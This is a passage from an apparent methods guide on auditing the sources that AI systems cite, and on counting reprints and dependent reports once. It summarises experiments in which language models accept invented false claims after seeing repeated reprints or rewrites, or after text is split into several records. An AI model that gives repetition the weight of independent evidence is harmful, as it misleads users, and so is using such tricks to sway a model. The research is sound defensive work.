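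That calculation treats all studies alike, whereas a good review gives more weight to large and careful ones, so a review's conclusion may be sounder than a simple count of its studies suggests. Pooling also produces an estimate that no single study had. Still, that estimate uses existing data, and the next review to pool the same studies adds little. An auditor who can get the lists of included studies should count the studies. If that takes too much work, the auditor can count heavily overlapping reviews as one unit and report the corrected covered area.

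A single overlap percentage for a whole group of reviews can mislead, because one unrelated review lowers it. If a fourth review with 12 different studies joins the three above, there are 48 inclusions and 32 studies. The result falls to 16 out of 96, or 17%, although the first three reviews overlap as much as before. Calculating the percentage for each pair avoids this. Any two of the original reviews share 8 of 16 studies, or 50%, and the fourth review shares none with any of them.

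Low overlap can also have trivial causes. A review from 2015 can't include a study from 2020. And if one review lists a trial under its first publication and another lists it under a duplicate, as could easily have happened with ondansetron, the trial takes up two rows and the overlap looks smaller than it is. Whoever fills in the table has to link the reports to their studies first. Reviews that don't describe how they selected studies, like those that spread the claim about β amyloid, often can't go into such a table. Treating them as documents that repeat findings, and tracing the findings they mention, is safer.

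### Questions without data

Findings can serve as the unit of counting only where somebody has observed or measured something. A dispute about whether a council may fine drivers on camera evidence alone has no dataset, and the nearest equivalent is an authority, such as a statute or a court ruling. If twenty law firms explain one ruling on their websites, a citation audit should count that ruling once. Authorities can also depend on each other. When a lower court follows a higher court because it must, it doesn't confirm the higher court's reasoning. A ruling that a later court has overturned shouldn't count as current law on either side.

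For an ethical question, such as whether cities should take road space from drivers to give it to buses, the closest unit is a distinct argument. One argument is that people without cars have been paying for roads they can't use, and another is that some disabled people depend on driving. Each argument counts once, even if fifteen columnists make it. Arguments are harder to tell apart than studies because they have no participants, dates or registration numbers to compare. A fixed list of sub-questions helps, as it does for claims. Even then, the comparison shows only whether the assistant left out arguments that appear in the corpus. It doesn't measure how strong they are, and one strong argument can outweigh five weak ones.

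Surveys can turn opinions into data. For example, a poll of 800 Mill Street residents supplies a finding on the empirical claim that most residents want to keep the lane, but it is not evidence about whether they are right to want that.

Many disputes are partly empirical and partly about values. Whether pharmacies should sell birth control without a prescription depends partly on how often women would use it wrongly, which studies can measure, and partly on how far the state should protect adults from their own mistakes. Counting six studies and four arguments together would produce a percentage with no clear meaning. It works better to split the question, count findings for the empirical part and arguments for the rest, and report a stance mix for each.

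## How much a dependent source adds

A reprint, a reworked press release and a second paper on the same survey all depend on an earlier source, but to different degrees. An auditor who counts each original source only once treats all three as adding nothing. That is clearly right for a reprint. For an article whose writer made some calls before agreeing with the earlier source, whether it is right depends on why a reprint adds nothing.

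### The argument for counting an origin once

In section 265 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein discusses someone who checks his memory of a timetable by picturing the timetable. If nobody can test that mental image, it can't confirm the memory. *Hauptli’s Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein’s Philosophical Investigations* paraphrases Wittgenstein's comparison as buying several copies of one newspaper to confirm a headline.

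Evidence counts for what it adds to the evidence a person already has. A second copy of a newspaper adds nothing to the first, because it would carry the same headline whether or not the headline was true.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, states the argument in terms of probability. If source X asserts a claim $H$, the strength of that evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that X would assert $H$ if it were true, divided by the probability that X would assert it if it were false. If source Y then agrees, the ratio gains a second factor:

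$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

Suppose a news agency is five times as likely to report that a bus lane shortened journeys if it did than if it didn't. A reader who started with even odds should now give 5 to 1, or 83%. A website that automatically publishes everything from the agency will carry the report whether or not it is true, so its copy multiplies the odds by 1 and the reader stays at 83%, however many such websites there are. A reader who mistook ten such pages for independent reports would arrive at odds of $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million to one.

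The copying doesn't have to be automatic. An editor who prints 40% of the agency's reports, depending on how much space there is, contributes a factor of 0.4/0.4, which is also 1. Goldman calls such a source a "non-discriminating reflector". In an example from Barnett's *Belief Dependence*, Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. If Beth is good at logic, Chad's answers are still right more often than not, but anyone who has seen Beth's answer learns from Chad's only whether he rolled a six. Similarly, a reprint with random typing errors adds nothing for someone who has seen the original.

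A source can also be redundant without copying any single other source. Barnett imagines a student who asks three friends a question and adopts the most popular answer. She may be more reliable than any of them, but her answer adds nothing for someone who already has all three friends' answers. A news round-up that reports what most other outlets are saying is redundant in the same way.

All of this assumes the auditor has already counted the original. Barnett points out that the original can still be informative to someone who has only seen a noisy copy. Suppose the council has deleted its press release, and three newspapers each garbled it in different places. Their versions together show more about the release than any one of them does, though no number of versions can be worth more than the release itself.

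### Editors who select and verify

The argument's weak point is the premise that a copy would contain the same claim whether or not the original was true. In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) rejects Goldman's principle that dependent opinions add nothing. In *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt explain his example of a weather forecaster whose followers repeat every forecast. The followers may be bad at predicting the weather but good at judging forecasters, so their choice of this one is evidence in the forecaster's favour.

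Jennifer Lackey (2013) makes a related objection, which Barnett discusses at length. She separates people who rely on a source critically, by assessing its reliability or looking for reasons to doubt it, from those who parrot it. Only the critical followers add something. Lackey thinks the parrots' irrationality explains why they add nothing, without any principle about dependence, because they would have repeated an unreliable source just as readily.

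Barnett replies that a parrot can be as accurate as the source it repeats. A website that mirrors a reliable agency will have the agency's excellent record, so an audit that weights sources by their track record would give every mirror full weight. Audits therefore need to treat accuracy and dependence separately.

Goldman's formula can accommodate an editor who verifies reports. Suppose an editor phones the council and a few bus drivers, then prints 60% of the agency's true reports and 30% of its false ones. When the report appears, the second factor is 0.6/0.3 = 2, so the reader's odds rise from 5:1 to 10:1, or 91%. A second reporter who was as good as the agency and worked independently would have raised them to 25:1, or 96%. On a logarithmic scale, where these factors add, the editor's check provides $\ln 2 / \ln 5$, or 0.43, times as much evidence as an independent report. Goldman accepts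 cases like this. He says a second opinion that depends partly on the first can still add evidence if its holder considered objections that the first person had missed.

Coady's forecaster is a harder case because the followers never check any of the forecasts. In response, Barnett separates the favourable assessment of a source from the later agreement with it. If outsiders know that Chad has judged Beth reliable and intends to copy her, they gain no further reason to trust her when he does. They would have had the same reason to trust her if Chad had been ill on the day of the exam.

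A newspaper's contract with a news agency is some evidence that the agency is reliable in general, but the auditor can count it only once, as a fact about the agency. The contract doesn't add support for each agency story the newspaper prints, let alone for one side of a dispute over a bus lane.

An auditor who counts editors' checks as evidence for a report also has to count the editors who checked it and declined to print it. With the same figures, an editor leaves out 40% of true reports and 70% of false ones, so a decision not to print multiplies the odds that the report is true by 0.57. If ten editors check independently and three of them print, the combined factor is $2^3 \times 0.57^7$, or about 0.16, so the ten decisions together make the report less likely to be true. An auditor who looked only at the three printed versions would multiply the odds by eight. In practice, nobody outside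 the newsrooms knows who declined or why. The checks also usually aren't independent, because forty editors who phone the same press officer have together made roughly one check.

A reprint rarely shows whether anyone verified it. The most workable rule is to give an unchanged reprint no extra weight and to look for signs of checking in other dependent sources, such as a corrected figure or a quotation from a new person. If an article contains a new observation, the auditor can record it as a separate finding, which is more precise than giving the whole article extra weight.

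### Separate judges of the same evidence

Sources can depend on each other even when none copies another. In one of Barnett's examples, millions of people determine the sex of a chick from the way it walks, and one person goes by its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If the millions say "male" and the one says "female", an observer should be undecided, because each of the millions was certain to give the same verdict as the others, though they may have discovered their method separately and never met. The same would be true of ten reporters who timed buses by correctly using the same faulty app.

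Reporters who decide for themselves are therefore not always independent in the sense that matters. In *The Value of Independence between Experts*, Wright (2024) distinguishes deciding autonomously from having different perspectives, and argues that both kinds of independence are valuable. The reporters with the faulty app decide autonomously but don't have different perspectives.

*A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) examines how much independent judgment adds when everyone judges the same material. Condorcet's jury theorem says that if each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent given the truth, a large enough jury will almost certainly reach the right verdict by majority. But jurors in a real trial see the same exhibits and hear the same witnesses, so their errors can be independent only given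 that evidence. The majority's reliability therefore can't exceed the probability that the evidence points the right way.

Suppose the evidence points the right way in 80% of cases and each juror reads it correctly 70% of the time. A single juror is right in 62% of cases, either by reading good evidence correctly (56%) or by misreading misleading evidence (6%). A majority of 11 jurors is right in about 75% of cases and a majority of 101 in 80%, and adding more jurors does not raise that figure. If 101 jurors were each right 62% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 99% of the time.

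Separate analyses of the same evidence add some support, but the reliability of that evidence limits how much. Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that agreement among experts who judge for themselves is a better guide to the truth than the same agreement among experts who take each other's word. He counts experts as autonomous even when they evaluate evidence supplied by someone else. Ten academics who each analyse the council's timings and find shorter journeys therefore provide more support than ten who quote the council's conclusion. If the council's clocks were wrong, though, all twenty academics would be wrong too.

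### The effective number of sources

When sources supply estimates, such as the number of minutes saved, a standard formula shows how many independent sources a dependent group is worth. Let each of $k$ estimates have an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and let the errors of any two have the correlation $\rho$ (rho), which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. The variance of their average is

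$$\frac{\sigma^2\,[1+(k-1)\rho]}{k}$$

The average of $n$ independent estimates has the variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

$$n = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

If the errors of $k$ sources have pairwise correlation $\rho$, the sources are worth $n = k/(1 + (k-1)\rho)$ independent ones. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, credit this result to Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. Ten sources at $\rho = 0.5$ are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent sources. As $k$ grows, $n$ approaches $1/\rho$, so sources at $\rho = 0.5$ are never worth more than two independent ones, however many there are.

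| Correlation of errors | 2 sources | 10 sources | 40 sources | No limit on sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 40 | No ceiling |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 8.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.95 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even weak dependence matters in a large group. At a correlation of 0.1, which an auditor might never notice, forty sources provide about as much information as eight independent ones. At 0.9, the tenth source adds almost nothing, so counting the whole group as one source does little harm.

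The correlation is between the sources' errors, which is different from how often the sources agree. Barnett notes that if Beth and Chad are each right five times in six, they must give the same answer at least two-thirds of the time, even with no connection between them. Reliable sources agree often because each is usually right, so an auditor who treated frequent agreement as a sign of copying would penalise the best sources.

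The formula also assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution, are equally large on average and have the same correlation for every pair. But a real collection might contain six reprints, three reworked articles and one separate investigation. It is better to apply the formula within each group that shares an origin and then add the results than to guess one correlation for all ten sources.

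### What counting once costs

Audits mostly deal with stances rather than estimates in minutes, and Shao and colleagues have an exact model for yes-or-no reports. They built it to test how language models respond to an instruction to count each source once, but it applies to any reader. In the model, two sources independently form a view of a hidden fact, such as whether journeys became shorter. Each source then issues three reports, and each report has some chance of reversing the source's view by mistake.

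Each report is right 65% of the time. The dependence varies, and it is the correlation between being right in one report and being right in another from the same source. At a dependence of 0, the source is always right and all the errors arise separately in the reports. At 1, the reports match the source exactly and all the errors come from the source. At values in between, both the source and the reports can introduce errors. At 0.3, for example, the source is right about 75% of the time, and each report contradicts it about 20% of the time.

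Since the model specifies every probability, Shao and colleagues can calculate exactly how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth. The last column below shows the probability that a reader who started at 50% would reach after seeing the three reports.

| Dependence | Second report adds | Third report adds | Three reports are worth | Reader's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
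| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 65% |

Counting the source once gives the reader 65% in every row, which discards evidence unless the dependence is complete. The top row shows why sources shouldn't be merged just because they share a label. Three reporters who work for one agency may still make their mistakes separately, and then their reports deserve full weight.

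If two of the three reports support a claim and one opposes it, together they count as exactly one supporting report at any dependence below 1, because the opposing report cancels one of the supporting reports.

Shao and colleagues also calculated the error of different counting rules as the average squared difference between the probability a rule produces and the correct one, using all six reports from both sources. An error of 0.0447 means a rule is typically off by about 21 percentage points, and an error of 0.0092 means it is off by about 10.

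| Dependence | Earliest report of each source | Majority of each source, counted once | Every report in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0447 | 0.0188 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.0235 | 0.0052 | 0.0092 |
| 0.6 | 0.0117 | 0.0012 | 0.0209 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0296 |

Counting once by keeping only the earliest report does worse than full counting at a dependence of 0.3 and better at 0.6, so neither rule is always the cautious choice. An auditor who merges loosely related articles can do worse than one who leaves them separate.

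Much of that loss comes from keeping only the earliest report from each source. When a source's reports split two to one, the earliest is the dissenting one a third of the time, and the rule then assigns the wrong stance to the whole source. Counting each source once, by its majority view, avoids this error and already beats full counting at 0.3. An auditor who merges reworked articles should therefore read all of them before choosing a stance, although reading one is enough for exact copies.

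The size of these errors depends on the set-up, which has three reports per source and a reader who knows every probability. With forty reports from one source, full counting would do far worse at a dependence of 0.3, because it would give the fortieth report as much weight as the first.

Shao and colleagues compared their values with the formula for estimates, which gives 1.88 instead of 1.70 at a dependence of 0.3 and 1.36 instead of 1.27 at 0.6. The gap widens in larger groups. Many agreeing reports leave no doubt about the source's view, so together they are worth only as much as that view. At a dependence of 0.3, this ceiling is 1.77 independent reports, compared with 3.3 in the formula, and at 0.6 it is 1.28, compared with 1.7. For long lists of agreeing yes-or-no reports, the formula therefore gives too much weight to the side with more repetition.

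### Copying inferred from shared errors

Auditors often can't see how a source got its information. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) dealt with this problem for databases, where many websites list facts about the same things and some copy from others. *Data Fusion* (2015) describes their approach, which treats shared false values as much stronger evidence of copying than shared correct ones. Two accurate sources will share many correct values without copying, but they are unlikely to make the same mistakes by chance.

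A simplified calculation shows how much a dependent source adds. Suppose two websites publish figures about bus lanes, and a fifth of the figures each finds itself are wrong. A wrong figure is equally likely to be any of ten values. If one site is copying, it takes 80% of its figures from the other and finds the rest itself.

| What the sites publish for one item | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Ratio |
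|---|---|---|---|
| Both have the correct figure | 0.64 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
| Both have the same wrong figure | 0.004 | 0.161 | 40 |
| They have different figures | 0.356 | 0.071 | 0.2 |

Suppose the auditor initially puts the probability of copying at 20%. If the sites share eight correct figures and differ on two, the probability falls to 4%. If one of the shared figures is wrong, it rises to 59% instead.

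The researchers use these probabilities to discount votes. In the example with the shared error, there is a 59% chance that one site copies, and a copier takes 80% of its figures from elsewhere. The chance that the site found a given figure independently is therefore $1 - 0.59 \times 0.8$, or 0.53, so its vote on that figure counts as 0.53 of a vote. In an example in *Data Fusion*, two of five sources copy from a third. In a plain majority vote, an error in that third source could win by three to two over the correct value from the two independent sources. Discounting the copiers' votes prevents this. The method also gives more weight to accurate sources.

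Accuracy can also show who copied from whom. If most of a website's figures are right, but most of the ones it shares with another site are wrong, it probably copied the shared ones from that site. Low overlap doesn't rule out copying, since a copier may take only a small part of its data from elsewhere.

This is difficult to apply to news articles because two articles may have only five or six checkable details in common, whereas two databases may share thousands. The auditor also can't count the disputed claim itself as a shared error. Assuming that journeys did not become shorter would make every pair of articles saying they did look like copies, which would settle the question in advance. Incidental mistakes are safer evidence, such as a misspelt name, a wrong opening date or two swapped digits. They show that two articles share an origin. One writer may have copied the other, or both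 may have used the same faulty document, but either way the articles count as dependent when estimating the effective number of sources.

### Choosing a value for the dependence

Auditors rarely know the correlation $\rho$. To measure it, they would need the same sources' answers to many earlier questions whose true answers are now known, but most audits have one disputed question and a few articles from each outlet. A correlation measured on sports results would also be a poor guide to a question about a bus lane, because the same two newspapers may do their own reporting on football and reprint a press release on transport.

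The overlap between two sources' data sometimes gives a lower bound on the correlation between their errors. *Combining Overlapping Information* examines experts whose opinions are dependent because they share information. If two teams each average the times of 1,000 journeys and have 500 of those journeys in common, the random errors of their averages have a correlation of 0.5. Any fault in the timing equipment that affected both teams would raise the correlation between their errors further.

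Otherwise the auditor has to rely on judgement. In *Assessing dependence*, Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000) tested ways of eliciting correlations from people. Direct estimates varied less than those derived by other methods, and averaging several methods could improve the result. These findings help a little, but agreement between two auditors wouldn't show that their figure is right.

For an audit, trying several values seems more useful than defending one. Exact copies can stay at 1. For articles that rework a common origin, 0.3, 0.6 and 1 cover the range from substantial extra work to none. For sources with no visible connection, 0 and 0.1 are reasonable, the latter because reporters on the same subject tend to read each other's work and call the same people. The same values should apply to the cited set and the reference corpus, and to both sides of the dispute.

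Suppose a collection has ten supporting articles that rework one press release and three independent opposing ones. The formula gives these supporting shares:

| Correlation among the ten articles | Effective number | Supporting share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 77% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 47% |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 34% |
| 1 | 1 | 25% |

The ten articles count as much as the three opposing ones at a correlation of 0.26, so the supporting side has the larger share only below that value. In the yes-or-no model, with reports that are right 65% of the time, the threshold is lower, at about 0.09. The auditor therefore does not need an exact correlation, only a judgment about whether the articles could be nearly independent. Ten rewrites of one press release almost certainly could not be, unless there are signs of separate reporting.

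## Whether people and language models discount repeated sources

Reprints add no evidence, but they can still persuade people. Readers may take three reprints of one agency report as three confirmations, so an assistant that cites reprints can make one side look stronger than it is. Auditors also often use language models to label and weigh documents, and a model that counts reprints as separate confirmations would bring the same error into the audit.

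### Experiments with people

In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) tested whether people discount agreement that comes from a single source. Participants read several texts that reached the same conclusion. In one condition the texts drew on separate primary sources, and in another they all drew on the same one. Across four experiments, participants were equally confident in the conclusion in both conditions. This happened even right after they had said that agreement between independent sources is more believable.

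Equal confidence might mean that people underrate independent sources rather than overrate copies. A sensible reader might suspect, for example, that four economists forecasting the same economy all used the same government figures. Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022) tested this explanation in *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus*. When the materials left it unclear whether the primary sources were independent, the illusion appeared again. When the materials made clear that the sources were independent, participants gave them more weight than the repeated source.

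Doubts about independence can't explain everything, though. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, had participants estimate a number from computer-generated signals and told them exactly how the signals were related. Some of the reports were averages that included a signal the participants had already seen. Suppose the first computer reports 10, and a second report of 6 is the average of that 10 and another computer's signal. The other signal must be 2, so the best estimate is the average of 10 and 2, which is 6. Someone who averages the two reports gets 8, which gives the first signal too much weight. Many participants made this mistake, while others corrected for the overlap. Drawing their attention to the underlying signals had a large effect on their estimates.

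People are therefore better at telling repeated sources from independent ones when someone explains how the sources are connected, which an assistant's list of links rarely does. None of these experiments used such a list. Many users never open the links, so the number of links may influence them more than the content of the sources.

### Language models that read several copies

Metales and colleagues ran a similar test on four language models. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, so the models couldn't have learned the answers in training. They put each claim into short reports from invented outlets, then asked each model whether the claim was true. Without any report, no model accepted more than 1% of the claims. The table shows the share each model accepted when given different reports.

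| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical reports from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three identical reports from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Ten identical reports | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three identical reports, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
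| Three identical reports, with a table of their origins | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |

Two reprints were enough to make Llama 3.2 and phi4 accept more claims as true. Llama 3.2 changed its answer from false to true on 52 of the 80 claims and never from true to false. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76%, but the increase wasn't statistically significant, since the model accepted 22 more claims and rejected 12 it had accepted before. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after one report, so copies could hardly raise its rate.

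Llama 3.2 seems to have responded to the number of outlet names, because three copies from a single outlet had no effect on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to wording instead, and accepted every claim once the three reports used different words. Rewording a report is easy and doesn't make it independent, so neither cue reliably indicates the number of sources.

The note about the shared source had no significant effect on Llama 3.2 or phi4, but Gemini 2.5 Pro discounted the reprints too much. Three reprints of one story should count as one report, which would have returned Gemini's acceptance rate to about 64%. Instead, it accepted none of the claims, nor any of the true claims about invented people. When it could answer "unsure", it gave that answer for every claim with the note, so it was probably withholding judgement more than rejecting the claims. An auditor who allows only "true" or "false"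 would miss this difference.

A mistaken note can also mislead a model. When the researchers described three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance fell from 100% to 36%. A false note that three copies were independent didn't significantly raise acceptance in any model. If an auditor gives such a model wrong information about sources, the model will probably discard good evidence.

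Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three. Prompt length doesn't explain phi4's drop, because it still accepted 93% when three copies were mixed with seven reports on other subjects. Some of phi4's answers to long lists hit the length limit and were counted as rejections, but excluding them only raises its acceptance rate after ten copies from 50% to 61%.

Copies had less influence when a claim contradicted something the models had learned in training. Going from no report to three copies raised acceptance of such claims from 7% to 24% for phi4 and from 6% to 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Disputed questions in an audit probably fall between the two cases, since a model's training will cover the subject but not the latest figures.

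All four models are now small or old. Llama 3.2 has 3 billion parameters and phi4 has 14 billion, and Google has released newer models than Gemini 2.5. The results still matter, though, because auditors use small models to label large collections cheaply.

### Recognising a shared study without using it

A more recent model can identify two papers as coming from one trial and still count them as two. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and four smaller models on medical claims, including the claim that erenumab, a migraine drug, makes migraines less frequent. For this claim, the researchers first gave the model the main report of a trial called STRIVE. They could then give it two more papers, a later analysis of STRIVE and the main report of a separate trial called ARISE.

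In the first task, the model received both extra papers and had to pick the independent one. GPT-5.5 was right in all ten attempts, whichever paper came first. In the second task, it received only one extra paper, judged the evidence as a whole and filled in a form that included a question about whether the added paper was independent corroboration. When that paper was the later STRIVE paper, GPT-5.5 wrongly answered yes in all five attempts. The results were the same for a drug for asthma and a treatment for kidney disease, making 30 correct answers in the first task and 15 wrong answers in the second.

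In 45 control runs that added either an exact repeat or nothing, GPT-5.5 never treated the evidence as new. It made that mistake only with new papers on an old trial. Text matching can't link such papers, so an audit that left both linking and weighing the sources to software could miss their dependence at both steps.

The two tasks ran in separate sessions, so GPT-5.5 couldn't see its own correct answer when it weighed the evidence. It might do better if it first sorted the papers by trial and then used its own list, but Krishna and colleagues didn't test that. In the kidney example, GPT-5.5 stopped making the error when they told it that the paper came from the same trial, or gave it a general rule about dependent studies. Neither helped Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model.

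They also gave the models study identifiers along with an instruction to combine papers by trial. On two further claims, about early HIV treatment and lung cancer, GPT-5.5's errors fell from four in five attempts to none, and it still credited the independent trial every time. Ministral-3-8B's errors fell from five to none on the lung cancer claim. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B made the error in every attempt, with or without the instruction.

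The evidence is limited in places. Repeating a prompt five times shows that a model is consistent, but it doesn't add a new case, so the result for GPT-5.5 rests on five claims, and the evidence for the remedy rests on two of them. The smaller models also often broke the required format. They gave valid answers to between 395 and 480 of the 550 prompts in the main comparison, while GPT-5.5 gave valid answers to all of them.

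### How splitting a text changes its weight

Audit software seldom gives a model whole web pages. It often splits them into passages and supplies each one as a separate record, as many AI assistants do when they search. A long page may then look like several sources.

Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, measured how dividing text into records affects the choices of four small open models. They presented the same 160 words from a document on one side of a dispute, in the same order, as either one record or four records of 40 words each. Splitting the text raised the probability that the model would choose that side by 10 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model and question set. Putting 40 words from each of four separate sources into one record, instead of four, lowered the probability by 9 to 32 points.

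Part of this effect comes from the extra headings and labels that four records bring. In a control test, the researchers gave every prompt six slots and the same length, and changed only whether the 160 words filled one slot or four. The four-slot version still influenced every model more, but the difference fell to between 1 and 13 points, and in a quarter of the comparisons it could have been chance.

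The direction of the effect isn't consistent either. Liu and colleagues wrote texts in different genres that all restated one advertising brief for a fictional product. Spreading the texts over four slots instead of one raised their influence on three models by 10 to 27 points but lowered it on Mistral-7B by 4 points. The order of the records could matter even more. In a test with independent sources, spreading the texts over four slots raised their influence on Qwen3-8B by 41 points in one order and lowered it by 50 points in the reverse order.

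A simple correction factor therefore could not fix a model's judgement afterwards. An auditor who uses a model to compare two collections should at least split both into records by the same rule and try the records in more than one order. Otherwise a difference in stance between them may come from how the software divided the pages. It is safer still not to ask the model for an overall verdict on a collection.

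### Telling a model to count each source once

The obvious remedy is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tried this on four recent language models, using the exact model of dependent reports described above. In each prompt, they included all six reports and all the probabilities, and instructed the language model to use only the earliest report from each source.

The instruction never helped two strong models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. They gave almost exactly the correct probability in nearly all of the 2,976 test cases without it, and when given it they followed the rule every time and so made the rule's error. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, normally gives too much weight to agreeing reports from one source, so the instruction's effect on its answers varied with how dependent the reports were. The table gives each model's typical error in percentage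 points.

| Dependence | Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, no instruction | Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, count once | Haiku 5.5, no instruction | Haiku 5.5, count once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0 | 21 | 12 | 21 |
| 0.3 | about 0 | 15 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.6 | about 0 | 11 | 15 | 11 |
| 1 | about 0 | about 0 | 18 | 3 |

The fourth model, GPT-6 Luna, improved without following the instruction, so checking compliance is a poor way to find out whether an instruction helps. At a dependence of 0, Luna's typical error fell from 28 to 25 points, although it gave the rule's answer in only 165 of 744 cases. In all but one of those cases, that answer was also the starting probability in the prompt, which Luna often repeated. At higher levels of dependence, any improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

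A milder note did almost no harm, but it helped less than the strict rule where Haiku needed help most. The note told the model that copies add nothing, that further original reports from a source may add something, and that it should avoid counting either too much or too little. Listing the reports under source headings, with no instruction, changed the average error very little.

The near-perfect scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol probably overstate how well they would do in an audit, where nobody can supply the probabilities. Both models matched the exact answer in all 998 cases when they had the numbers. When Shao and colleagues described the dependence in words and withheld some of the numbers, Opus 5.5 matched it in 319 cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435. Some of that drop was unavoidable, since no one could calculate the exact answer without the missing numbers.

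Information about sources can also weaken evidence that isn't repeated. *Copies or Sources?* (Gao and colleagues, 2026), which Shao and colleagues cite, measures how models count restated evidence when they combine reports from other AI agents. In that study, statements about sources could reduce the effect of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 on the log-odds scale, or at most about three percentage points for a model close to 50%. This small loss would affect whichever side has more independent sources.

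### Grouping sources before a model judges them

Because instructions work unevenly, changing what the model sees seems better. Metales and colleagues tested this with a stream of true and false claims that a judge model had to accept or reject. In one version, the judge saw every report of a claim. In the other, a program first grouped the copies, and the judge saw only the earliest report from each group. The researchers inserted the claims into real news articles and ran their copy detection, including the test for new names and figures, on those articles. The judge read only the outlet's name and the sentence with the claim.

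| Claims accepted | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per group | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, spread by reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| False, spread by machine rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| False, spread by rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| False, from two colluding outlets | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

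The results for reprints look better than they should because the same text-matching program had found those groups of reprints. The rewrites are a fairer test. In the last row, Llama 3.2 stopped accepting a good share of the true claims, since it had accepted some of them only because they were repeated. Grouping did not help with colluding outlets, which published separate articles making the same false claim.

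Missed copies can undo much of the benefit. If a program misses edited reprints at the 8% rate given above and the misses are independent, it has a 57% chance of missing at least one of ten. The judge then sees two apparent sources. But misses may cluster. When the researchers generated 20 networks of ten machine rewrites each, the test for new names and figures missed at least one copy in 15% of the networks, compared with the 46% expected if the same number of misses had been spread at random.

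A citation audit can go further than this experiment by never asking a model to weigh sources against each other. A model can label the stance of each document in a fresh session, with no information about how often a text recurs. An ordinary program can then count each group. In ProClaim, Ai and colleagues likewise keep the extracted facts outside the model's prompt, where the model can't lose or reword them.

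Automatic graders also sometimes check the number of sources separately from their independence. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes a prompt for judging only whether an answer relies on at least two sources for its main claim. According to the prompt, a later step will assess whether those sources are independent. An audit that used only the first step would accept an answer whose two sources were reprints of the same text.

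Models can still help group repeated sources, since recognizing repetition appears to be easier than discounting it. An AI assistant's draft labels for the pairs of news articles agreed well with those of the two human labellers, at 0.84 or better, where 1 is perfect agreement. The assistant also had the copy detector's similarity score, which may have made its task easier.

People should check a sample of the groups without seeing what the program decided. The sample needs both pairs that the program merged and pairs on the same event that it kept apart, because the two kinds of error have opposite effects. It also has to be fairly large. Metales and colleagues first found no wrong merges among 11 pairs of independent reports, but a result from so few pairs is compatible with a true error rate as high as 26%. With one wrong merge among 100 such pairs, the upper limit is 5%.

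It makes sense to calculate error rates separately for each side of the dispute. Suppose a corpus contains ten independent reports on each side, plus 20 reprints of the supporting ones. If the program misses a fifth of the reprints and counts those four as new sources, the corpus has 14 supporting units and 10 opposing ones. The supporting share is then 58% instead of 50%, because all the program's mistakes are on the supporting side.

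Human labels have limits too. Liu and colleagues point out that if copying and independent reporting could have produced exactly the same text, no rule based only on the text can always tell which did. Labellers therefore also need the outside evidence described above, such as agency credits and trial registrations. If the origin is still uncertain, they should label the pair "unclear", and the auditor can calculate the stance mix twice, counting the two documents first as one source and then as two.

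## Choosing the unit and calculating the stance mix

Once the auditor has grouped the sources, they can calculate a stance mix for each unit from the same cited set, and these mixes can differ widely. Which one matters depends on what the auditor wants to find out.

| Question | Unit to count |
|---|---|
| Which position do people meet most often when they follow the assistant's links? | Documents |
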